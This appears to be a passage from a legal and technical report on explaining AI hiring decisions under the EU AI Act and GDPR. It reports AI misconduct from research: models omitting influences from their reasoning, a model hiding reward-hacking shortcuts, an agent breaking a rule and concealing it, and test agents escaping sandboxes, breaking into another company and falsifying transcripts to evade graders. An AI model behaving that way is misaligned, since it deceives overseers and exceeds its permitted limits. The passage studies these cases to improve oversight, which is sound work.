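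If the mail server delivered 301 letters and the recruitment log contains 300, the system may have sent a letter without logging it, or an employee may have sent one by hand from the same account. Zhao would not decide between these explanations until another record identified the sender. If the approval server had lost its January records, an auditor should report a record-keeping failure rather than assume that the approvals were never given. Zhao illustrates the method with invented records and has not yet tested how well auditors can apply it.

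One proposal submitted to the IETF would have independent parties hold the records of what agents did, because operators can change logs they control. The AI Act does not require this, nor does it require the employer to keep the mail server's log, which is useful because it is independent of the recruitment system. If the employer deletes the mail server's log after 30 days but keeps the recruitment log for a year, it will have no way to check for missing letters when the candidate complains in September.

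## What explanation a person affected by a decision is owed

Even an accurate and complete log does not explain a rejection to the candidate, but EU law gives her separate rights to an explanation. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, she can ask the employer to explain a high-risk system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR adds a right to a more detailed explanation if no human had a real part in the decision. Neither law entitles her to the whole log, but under the GDPR she can get a copy of her own data in it.

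### Which decisions Article 86 covers

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a Commission page with the consolidated text, marks no changes to this article from the 2026 amendment. A person has a right to an explanation if:

- the deployer took the decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output;
- the system is on the Annex III list, in any area except critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way;
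- she considers that this has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The candidate's rejection meets these conditions even though the recruiter approved it, because the system does not have to decide alone. An employer could argue that the recruiter formed her own view and ignored the score, but that is hard to believe if the log shows that she saw only the score and a one-line reason.

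The candidate doesn't have to prove discrimination before she asks for an explanation, because the last condition depends on her own view. A court would probably judge for itself whether the effect was significant.

Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only as part of a regulated product. If diagnostic software of this kind misses a patient's tumour, the patient has no right to an explanation under that article, even though the hospital must keep the software's log.

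The right's start date is less clear. Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, while the amendment postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III, including those on classification, so until December 2027 an employer can argue that no hiring system is legally high-risk yet. The exemption for existing systems also seems to extend to Article 86, so a candidate scored by an unchanged older system in 2029 may have only her GDPR rights.

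### What the employer has to explain

The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not define "role" or "main elements". The role presumably includes what the system did, what it produced and how the recruiter used the result. The main elements should include the requirement that the candidate supposedly failed and the facts the employer relied on.

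Her rejection letter contains only the sentence "You do not meet a mandatory requirement", which is not enough. An adequate explanation could still be short:

> We use an AI system to read, score and check applications. It scored yours 38 out of 100 and recorded your safety certificate as having expired on 20 November 2024. The job requires a valid certificate. A recruiter approved the rejection after seeing the score and a one-line reason, but did not see the certificate.

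The candidate could reply the same day with a certificate valid until 2029. To write this explanation, the employer needs five of the ten steps in her trace: the profile, the job requirement, the score, the check and the approval. The explanation gives only the reason the scoring agent stated, which may not be what determined the score.

BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), the social affairs ministry, points out in a manual for businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. This reading seems right, because an explanation is hardly meaningful if a candidate can't use it to spot a mistake about her certificate.

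The deployer must give the explanation even if only the provider understands how the system works, which is another reason to secure access to information in the contract. Article 86 sets no deadline and gives no right to a new decision. The original Act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million includes Article 26 but not Article 86, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends largely on national law.

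### Exceptions and overlapping rights

Article 86(2) lets EU law, or national law that complies with it, restrict the right or make exceptions. Article 86(3) applies the right only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. The most important overlap is with the GDPR. For loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also provides a right to an explanation.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. That criticism is fair for fully automated decisions, but if a recruiter really weighs the system's score against the application, the GDPR right to an explanation normally does not apply and Article 86 provides one instead. This could be the more common case in hiring, since the Act requires human oversight.

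### Telling candidates that a system is in use

Candidates are unlikely to ask for an explanation if they don't know that an AI system scored them. Article 26(11), as the European Commission reproduces it, therefore requires deployers to inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. The employer must inform candidates, including those it hires, without waiting for a request. For law enforcement systems, the EU's data protection directive for the police determines what people are told.

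Article 26(11) does not require the deployer's notice to give reasons for a decision. Recital 93 of the Act adds that the notice should cover the system's intended purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation.

The paragraph also doesn't specify when to give the notice, whereas Article 26(7) requires employers to inform their workers before using a system. The application form is an obvious place for the notice. The employer should record which version of the form each candidate saw, because the recruitment system's log may not include that information.

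### The GDPR and a refused phone contract

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide this information without being asked, and Article 15(1)(h) lets people request it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested her credit standing was very good. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but not how it had reached her score.

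An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not given the customer enough explanation, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the decision. She challenged the refusal, and the next court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

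In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of her data the agency used. The agency must provide it even if the process is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough.

An employer that sends the candidate all ten step records has not explained the decision, even if the records contain everything needed to explain it. But without records, the employer may only be able to describe how the system normally works, not what it "actually applied" to her application.

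The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. The candidate might be told, "With a valid certificate, you would have scored 81." Her trace doesn't contain that number, so the employer or provider would have to rerun the scoring with the correct date.

Her ordinary right of access may be even more useful, because it applies whether or not a human took part in the decision. It covers personal data that the organisation generated itself, so she can ask for the profile and the score. She would then see the word "expired" and could have it corrected under Article 16 of the GDPR.

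### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it did not have to disclose more because of a trade secret. The Court held that if an organisation believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

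A recruitment vendor may regard its scoring instructions as secret, and the employer may have promised not to disclose them. That promise would not justify refusing the candidate all information, so the vendor contract should allow the employer to give the instructions to an authority or court. Article 86 has no equivalent procedure, though a court might well take the same approach under that article.

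### Whether the recruiter's approval counts

The GDPR right can still apply when a human briefly approves a decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Court's earlier SCHUFA ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

If recruiters almost always follow the score, a candidate could argue that the reasoning in SCHUFA also applies to hiring. The log's record of how often recruiters overrule the system would be important evidence. But the comparison isn't exact, because in SCHUFA one company calculated the score and another used it, while here the employer runs the system itself.

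### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate Digital Omnibus on data. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, the proposal would move Article 22, on automated decisions, away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states appeared to have dropped this change.

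A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), seems to keep the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, but adds that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it. The draft also treats some access requests as abusive, for example if someone offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. An employer might try to use this against a candidate who is collecting evidence for a discrimination claim, but seeking evidence is different from seeking a benefit for withdrawing the request.

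The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament is expected to adopt its position in February and that negotiations will follow. A draft from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The right to an explanation therefore seems likely to survive, but its final wording is not settled.

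### When a record can answer a legal question

An employer can explain a decision accurately only if its records contain the answer. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can meet the duty to record events and still be unable to answer the legal question that someone asks later. He defines this precisely. A record E answers a question D if there is a procedure f that recovers the correct answer from the record:

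`f(E) = the true answer to D`

If two different courses of events would leave the same record but require different answers, no procedure can always derive the correct answer from that record. The reasoning is the same as in Zhao's proof about missing log entries.

Janssen considers only yes-or-no questions about specific events. To answer them, he argues, a record needs two things. One is a category that connects an event to a legal concept, such as "this file is proof of a mandatory qualification". The other is the relation on which the answer depends, such as "this line of the profile comes from that file". He applies this to four questions:

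| Question | What a bare log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | an agent sent something | the kind of data, and whether the channel leads outside |
| Could a human have intervened? | the action took place | who had the authority to stop it, and how much time they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | one agent read a file and another sent a message | whether the message drew on the file |
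| Was delegated authority valid when an agent used it? | the agent acted | what the authority covered, and whether anyone had withdrawn it |

Protecting the log against tampering does not solve this problem, because it preserves only what the log already contains. Recording more events of the same kind doesn't solve it either.

### Was the candidate's certificate considered?

The hiring trace shows how much depends on the content of each entry:

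| Step | What it shows about the certificate |
|---|---|
| 1. The application arrives | the system received the certificate, but not that any agent read it |
| 2. The tool extracts the text | the tool read both dates correctly |
| 3. The reading agent writes the profile | the agent had the correct text and got the expiry date wrong |
| 4. The profile goes to the scoring agent | the scoring agent did not receive the certificate |
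| 5. The scoring agent fetches the requirements | a valid certificate was mandatory |
| 6. The scoring agent rates the candidate | the agent gave an expired certificate as its reason |
| 8. The checking agent confirms the score | the agent did so without the certificate |
| 9. The recruiter approves the rejection | she did so without seeing the certificate |

An agent processed the candidate's valid certificate, but the certificate did not count in her favour and the recruiter never saw it. If the employer wrote that it had "considered all documents", the statement might be literally true, depending on what "considered" means, and still mislead her.

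The trace can settle these points only because it includes the content of each step. Step 5 identifies the certificate as mandatory, which establishes the category, and the input of step 3 shows how the certificate relates to the profile. Janssen's criterion works well here, and it suggests a test that an employer could use before buying a system: write down the questions a rejected candidate might ask and check whether a sample log contains the answers.

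### Where the argument is weak

The claim is partly true by definition, because Janssen's "bare log" has no categories or relations and so can't answer questions that depend on them. He acknowledges that his criterion may be trivial if records in real use already contain those categories and relations.

A detailed trace often contains the information needed to explain a decision, even without special labels. Anyone who reads "Valid until 20 November 2029" next to a profile entry saying "expired" can see the problem. Labels are more useful for searching thousands of traces automatically, or when the log omits the text.

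The standard is also stricter than courts need. A judge can consider an incomplete log alongside the application and the recruiter's testimony, and apply the rules on the burden of proof. A record that only raises a suspicion can still matter a lot, particularly in a discrimination case.

Janssen has not yet tested the criterion. He plans to give three groups of experts the same cases. One group would get a plain log, the second would get the log and the links between events, and the third would get the log, the links and legal categories. If the experts with the plain log do as well on questions about relations as those with the fullest records, the criterion is false or trivial.

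Even if the experiment succeeds, the criterion will not cover explainability, fairness or non-discrimination, which Janssen excludes. Meeting the criterion is also necessary but not sufficient, because a well-labelled record can be incomplete or false.

### Three separate questions

A candidate who asks "Why was I rejected?" may want to know any of three things:

| Question | How to answer it | In the candidate's case |
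|---|---|---|
| What happened? | read the trace and check that it is reliable | the reading agent recorded a valid certificate as expired, and the recruiter approved the rejection |
| Why did the system produce that result? | change the inputs and repeat the relevant steps | unknown until someone repeats the scoring with the correct date |
| Was the result justified? | compare the decision with the evidence, the job requirements and the law | no, because she had every required qualification |

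A mistake along the way does not by itself make the decision unjustified. If another applicant's certificate really had expired, rejecting him for lacking a mandatory qualification could be justified even if the agent had copied the wrong date from it.

Article 86 mainly covers what happened and the grounds for the employer's decision. The GDPR requires more explanation of why the system produced its result, at least for fully automated decisions, but that can be hard to establish even with a complete trace. Neither right to an explanation requires the employer to prove that the rejection was justified. To dispute the rejection, the candidate can use her GDPR right to contest a fully automated decision, where it applies, or bring a discrimination claim if she has grounds for one.

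## Why the decisions of one agent with a broad remit are hard to explain

The employer can explain the candidate's rejection in a few sentences because the four agents had to give one another a written profile, a score with a reason, and a confirmation. A single agent that does the whole job doesn't need to write these down, so its log can be complete and accurate without showing why the candidate got 38 points.

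### The same candidate, screened by one agent

Suppose the employer replaces the four agents with one that is instructed to "Screen the applicants for this job and reply to them". It has tools for reading attachments, searching earlier applications and the web, recording scores and sending email. Nannini and colleagues include a similar recruitment agent in their list of common types, which ranks candidates, screens them by chat, schedules interviews and drafts rejections.

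A shortened log of the candidate's run could look like this:

| Step | Action | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | model call: plan the work | the instruction and the application form |
| 2 | tool call: extract text from the scan | "Issued 20 November 2024. Valid until 20 November 2029." |
| 3 | tool call: fetch the job requirements | a valid safety certificate is mandatory |
| 4 | tool call: search earlier applications | files of three people hired for similar jobs |
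| 5 | tool call: search the web for her last employer | a news report that the company went bankrupt |
| 6 | tool call: reopen the application form | a career history with an eight-month gap |
| 7 | tool call: record the result | "38 out of 100, weaker match than other applicants" |
| 8 | recruiter approves the rejection | saw the score and the one-line reason |
| 9 | tool call: send the letter | "We have chosen other applicants" |

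Between these steps the agent's model decides what to do next, and each time it receives everything that came before.

An investigator can trace the letter back to the score in step 7, but no further. The log is consistent with several explanations for that score. The agent may have confused the two dates, as the reading agent did in the pipeline. It may also have read them correctly and marked her down for the gap in her career, for her employer's bankruptcy, or because she doesn't resemble the three people hired earlier.

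The employer can still use the log to rule out several errors, because it shows that the text extraction worked, the agent fetched the right requirements, and the certificate was in its context when it scored her. The log would also show conduct that is objectionable whatever the reason for it, such as opening an applicant's health records. By comparing many runs, the employer might find that the agent runs web searches mainly on applicants with foreign employers. That would be worth knowing even if nobody could say how the search results affected the scores.

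A single agent also can't lose a document in a handoff. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for explaining agents, contrasts this design with multi-agent systems, where the difficulties lie in communication, coordination and working out which role was responsible. With one agent, the difficulties are following long plans, justifying the choice of tools and connecting the outcome to what the agent remembered. Most existing methods for explaining AI decisions help little with either design, because they were designed for models that turn one input into one prediction.

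### What the handoffs contributed

A handoff limits what can have influenced the next step. In the pipeline, the scoring agent received only the profile and the job requirements. Unless the profile mentioned the candidate's photograph or home address, an investigator could therefore rule them out as causes of the low score without knowing how the model works. The single agent has read the whole application by step 7, and any part of it may have influenced that step.

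The profile also had a stated purpose, so an auditor could judge whether it was correct. A single agent may write notes as it works, but an auditor has no specification for checking a note such as "experience seems thin".

Roles also make unusual behaviour easier to spot. If the drafting agent in the pipeline opened an applicant's certificates, a simple rule could flag it, because drafting a letter doesn't require them. But an agent told to screen applicants has some justification for opening nearly anything. For example, a conscientious recruiter might also have done the web search in step 5.

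Finally, every application takes the same path through the pipeline, so a run that skips a check stands out among 10,000 others. The single agent chooses its steps for each application, so a difference between two runs is not necessarily a fault. If it reads one applicant's certificate twice and another's only once, the cause could be a fault or a sensible response to a blurred scan.

These gaps make it easy for an employer to produce a justification that had nothing to do with the decision. The employer could search the candidate's file, find the eight-month gap and present that as the reason. Such a justification proves little about the run because, as Wang and colleagues explain, different runs can have the same supporting evidence, so no one can tell from the evidence alone how the agent reached its conclusion.

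### Each agent in a pipeline is opaque too

A sceptic could reply that splitting the work among four agents only helps locate an error, without explaining it. The pipeline's log shows that the reading agent's model received two correct dates and wrote down the wrong one, but not why. Each agent's model is just as opaque as the single agent's.

This is correct, but the narrower question is much more useful. The employer can correct the candidate's profile without knowing why the model confused the dates. The provider can also test that one model call on hundreds of certificates, because the inputs are short and everyone agrees on the right answers. They can do neither when the question is why an agent that read an entire application and several other files gave 38 points.

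The objection is stronger for the scoring agent. If the profile had been correct and the scoring agent had still given her 38 points as a "weaker match than other applicants", the employer would have nearly the same problem as with the single agent, though with fewer possible causes. Dividing the work exposes errors in what one agent passes to another, but an auditor still can't look up how an agent reached an overall judgment about a person.

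The employer could also tell the single agent to write a profile before it scores anyone. That would restore the comparison that exposed the wrong date, and it would take almost no extra work. But the agent would still have the full application in its context when it chose the score, so it could rely on something the profile leaves out.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can include this text. If the single agent had written "safety certificate expired in November 2024, mandatory requirement not met" just before step 7, the investigator would have found the likely cause quickly. But models often leave things that influenced them out of this reasoning.

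The Anthropic paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often models' written reasoning mentioned something that had influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When they switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

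A job application contains many potential hints of this kind. If a well-known referee praises an applicant, the agent may raise the applicant's score and then justify it with three paragraphs about qualifications, without mentioning the referee.

Training can make the omissions more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts, meaning ways of earning a good grade without doing the task properly. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

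| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model took more shortcuts but mentioned them less. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This was a small experiment, not part of any product, but a recruitment vendor could make the same mistake. If it trained an agent to avoid mentioning applicants' ages, the agent might stop mentioning age without learning to ignore it.

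### Why the reasoning is still worth keeping

The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of Google's run. Written reasoning can also contain admissions that appear nowhere else. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. The model wrote in its reasoning that a rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It then broke the rule and hid this from the user in its answer. A log of only the tool calls and the answer would have made the run look much more innocent.

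The reasoning can be valuable in much larger investigations. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI concluded that its current system for monitoring such reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

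The same case shows that agents can falsify such evidence. The agents had looked into ways to edit their own transcripts because they expected a grader to read them. METR found that they had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These falsifications were all small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

A model's written reasoning seems to be most reliable when the task is too hard to do without it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor on such tasks. Scoring one application may not be hard enough. A capable model could probably settle on 38 points without writing anything, in which case the score need not depend on the text before it.

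Models are also getting better at working without written reasoning. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute expects in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

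Training can also make a model more likely to report what influenced its answers. Turpin and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to report when a cue in its instructions had influenced it, then put it through training that rewarded following misleading cues. Afterwards, 6% of its answers exploited a cue without reporting it, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage. A recruitment provider that trains its own models could try something similar, but the improvement may not carry over to influences the training did not cover.

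Mickens (2026) takes the stricter view, in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, that no security measure that depends on a model's account of itself can be completely sound. He reasons that a language model computes with numbers and translates to and from language only at the start and the end, and that something can always get lost in that translation. His conclusion seems right for security, because an attacker needs only one gap. But a dispute about a job application has a lower standard, and a court can give weight to evidence that is only probable.

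The agent's written reasoning is therefore better evidence of what it considered in the candidate's case than of what it ignored. If the agent wrote that her certificate had expired, the investigator has a strong lead and can check it against the scan. But the agent's failure to mention her sex or the gap in her career is only weak evidence that they played no part.

### How much of the reasoning a deployer can see

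The employer may never receive the full text of the model's reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally gave business customers summaries of their main models' reasoning instead of the original. A summary can make a decision even harder to explain, because the software that writes it may omit an important line. Terms differ between models and change often, so an employer should ask its vendor whether the log contains the original reasoning or a summary.

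Google Cloud lets customers choose a thinking level for Gemini models, and at a lower level the model uses fewer tokens to reason before it answers. In some settings, customers must also include "thought signatures", which are encrypted records of the model's earlier reasoning, in their next request, or it fails. A log could therefore contain an accurate record of the agent's reasoning that nobody at the employer or the recruitment vendor can read.

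If the model's supplier keeps the original text, the recruitment system's log does not contain it and the employer does not control it, so Article 26(6) does not require the employer to retain it. An employer that wants the full text can choose a system with an open-weight model, which a company can run on its own servers, or negotiate for access before signing the contract. It should also log the thinking level, because a low setting may explain why a run contains hardly any reasoning.

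### Replaying the decision with one input changed

Replay doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself. It is the counterfactual test again, except that the investigator changes an input instead of correcting a step. For the candidate, each suspicion needs its own change:

| Suspected cause | Change for the replay |
|---|---|
| the agent confused the two dates | remove the date of issue from the certificate's text |
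| the gap in her career | extend her last job to fill the gap |
| her employer's bankruptcy | return no results for the web search |
| her sex | change her first name and other references to her sex |

The investigator can do this in two ways. The first is to keep everything up to step 6 as logged, change the one detail and repeat only the scoring. This takes little computation, but the logged context may already contain the agent's remarks about the original detail. If the agent noted "certificate expired" after step 2, removing the date of issue from the scan leaves that note in place, and the score may stay low because of it.

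The other way is to start again from step 1. That avoids leftover notes, but the agent may take a different path. It might skip the web search, or call a tool it did not use in January, so the log has no stored result for that call. Live results would not help much, since web pages and databases may have changed since then. This problem is smaller in the pipeline, because the investigator can change one line of the profile and rerun a single agent with a fixed task.

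### How many repeats a reliable answer needs

One replay proves very little because results vary from run to run. Suppose the agent rejects the candidate half the time, whatever her certificate says. If the investigator runs the original and the changed version once each, there is a one in four chance that the agent rejects the first and accepts the second, which would make the change look decisive even though it had no effect.

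The number of repeats depends on the size of the effect. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent rejects the original application and q the share in which it rejects the changed one. The standard approximation for the number of runs of each version is:

`n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²`

With that many runs, the investigator has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of seeing one where none exists.

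| Original rejected | Changed version rejected | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | about 17 |
| 70% | 50% | about 90 |
| 60% | 50% | about 385 |
| 55% | 50% | about 1,560 |

An investigator needs only a few dozen runs to confirm a date confusion that nearly always leads to rejection. Detecting subtle discrimination, such as a woman's name raising the rejection rate from 50% to 55%, takes more than 3,000 runs in total for her application alone. Testing many applicants with a few runs each makes more sense for that kind of bias, but it would no longer show what happened in her case.

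Comparing scores takes fewer runs than comparing rejections. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, about 40 runs of each version are enough to detect a five-point difference, and a handful are enough to detect a 40-point difference.

Testing several possible causes at once also raises the risk of a false alarm. If an investigator tests four changes, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that at least one harmless detail appears to have affected the decision can be as high as 19%. The investigator should decide in advance which changes to test, and repeat any surprising result with fresh runs.

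All of this assumes that the model from January still exists. Henry reports that in the OpenAI case, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. A recruitment vendor whose supplier has withdrawn a model is in the same position. A sensible first step is to rerun the original application unchanged. If the system now gives her between 70 and 80 points every time, the investigator is testing a different system from the one that rejected her.

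Replay also requires the full content of the original run, so the test is no longer possible once the employer has deleted the application and kept only a reduced record. An employer that receives a complaint should therefore run the replays early.

A successful replay gives the candidate the kind of answer that the Court of Justice suggested could be enough under the GDPR. It shows that the detail made a difference, but not how. Her certificate and the career gap might have counted against her only in combination, and testing one change at a time can easily misrepresent such an effect.

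### Reading the model's internal activity

The most direct approach would be to look inside the model while it scores her. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, is becoming more useful for investigations. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team now helps investigate incidents, which often requires working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

The team has also moved away from its old goal of a complete account of how models work, and now focuses on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. Two of the leading groups in the field no longer prioritise a full explanation of a model's behaviour, so an employer shouldn't plan on having one by December 2027.

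*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that partly explains a model's internal activity by translating it into ordinary text. Two models are trained together, one to describe the activity and the other to reconstruct it from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain.

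In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases where the model had inferred that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The method can also reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. If the description for a hiring agent mentions the candidate's sex just before the score, the investigator has a good reason to run the replay with a different name.

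However, it would not prove that the model used the applicant's sex, because a model can register that an applicant is a woman without using that fact, just as a recruiter can. The training also does not directly reward descriptions for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, including varying the prompt, which is a form of replay.

Simpler tools could alert an employer that the agent was gaming its task in a particular run, but they would not explain why one applicant got 38 points and another 60. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), for example, reports an internal signal that accompanies shortcuts, and detectors that pick it up while the model is running.

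Access remains the larger obstacle with closed models, but an employer that uses an open model has more options. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their tools for several open models. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published an improved method for reading the concepts a model represents midway through its computation. They demonstrated it on an open model and describe their results as preliminary.

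Even people with much better access have not always used such methods. Henry searched METR's 91-page report on the OpenAI incident and found no mention of interpretability or the model's activations. He argues that the model seemed unreadable partly because nobody had tried to read it. He also accepts that the tools are young and quotes the DeepMind team's view that most of them struggle with complex tasks and long chains of reasoning. When an agent with a broad remit screens applicants for a month, its work involves both.

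### Whether an agent that drifts can comply with the Act

An agent's behaviour can change after the sale, for example when it builds up a memory or a supplier updates its model. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

Under the Act, the provider assesses a particular system before it goes on the market, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. But if nobody can trace how an agent's behaviour has changed, nobody can tell whether the change was exempt, and the provider cannot show that the agent in use is still the one it assessed.

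This reasoning is convincing for untraceable drift, but the conclusion probably covers fewer agents than it first appears to, because many causes of drift can be recorded. A provider can save each version of the agent's memory, fix the version of the model and log every change of instructions. Some drift would still have no recorded cause, such as drift from a supplier's unannounced update.

A provider can also detect drift without knowing which internal change caused it. Suppose it keeps 200 invented applications and has the agent score them every month. If the average score falls from 61 to 57 and the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average change is 10/√200, or about 0.7 points. A 4-point drop is far too large to be chance, so the provider can suspend the agent and look for the cause.

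Tracing drift is also a different task from explaining decisions. CEN's draft standard requires only a sufficient account of whether the system matched the marketed version and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent with a fixed model and no memory could consistently meet that standard even if nobody could explain any of its scores. The Act's technical requirements may therefore be less of an obstacle to unexplainable agents than Nannini and colleagues' conclusion suggests. The employer's duty to explain its decisions is a more serious obstacle.

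### Whether a human can oversee such an agent

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue more broadly in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and lawmakers can divide responsibility between people with distinct roles. In their view, these assumptions are fragile for agents, and the oversight rules are poorly suited to systems that work largely without humans.

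The main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Over a month, the agent found popular drinks and adjusted its stock sensibly. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console.

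No single output explains the loss. A supervisor who approved each sale would have seen a series of small, mostly plausible decisions. A hiring agent could fail in the same way, gradually coming to prefer applicants who resemble last year's, even though any one rejection might look reasonable.

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can monitor its operation, notice unexpected behaviour and correctly interpret its output. If the recruiter sees only "38 out of 100" and can't find out what the number reflects, she can hardly interpret it, though she can still overrule it.

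The criticism is less persuasive as a reading of the whole of Article 14. The article expressly ties the oversight measures to the system's level of autonomy as well as its risks and context, so the legislators did consider systems that act with little supervision. It also doesn't require anyone to follow every step. A recruiter could oversee the outcome without understanding the agent by reading the application herself before looking at the score.

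This solution is expensive because independently reading 10,000 applications a month, at five minutes each, takes about 833 hours, or roughly five full-time recruiters. Paying for that cancels much of the benefit of buying the agent, but without it recruiters will end up approving scores they can't interpret. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore seem right about the practical difficulty, even if the text of the Act is less restrictive than they suggest.

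### Narrowing the agent's remit

The best reply to both criticisms is to give the agent less to decide. Much of a hiring process doesn't require a language model's judgment. For example, once a certificate's expiry date is in a database, an ordinary program can compare it with the current date, and everyone can see why it reached its result. The agent then only has to copy the date correctly, which a second program or a person can check against the scan.

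The employer can also restrict what the agent may open and do. Nannini and colleagues recommend placing such limits outside the language model, because an instruction such as "do not open health records" works only if the model follows it. If the agent's account has no access to those records, the investigator can rule them out as an influence on the score, just as with information that never passed through a handoff.

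Mickens proposes a related technique called taint tracking, in which software labels data from a given source and follows it through the system. The operator defines in advance which parts of the system that data must never influence. A recruitment provider could use this to block any score that depends on web search results. The check would have to treat everything the model writes after reading those results as affected by them, so the scoring would need a separate model call that had not received them.

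That last step brings back a handoff. A provider could let a broad agent collect documents, answer applicants' questions and book interviews, and then pass a fixed set of facts to a separate scoring call with a narrow task. The employer would keep most of the convenience, and an auditor could again read the full input to the part with legal consequences.

For decisions that stay with a broad agent, Raza and colleagues suggest a standard bundle of records called a Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains a summary of the agent's plan, its tool calls with their results, hashes of the evidence, and information on the policies and fairness checks that applied. They have not yet tested it in a working system. The packet would make the record easier to use, but a summary of the plan has the same weakness as any other account the agent gives of itself.

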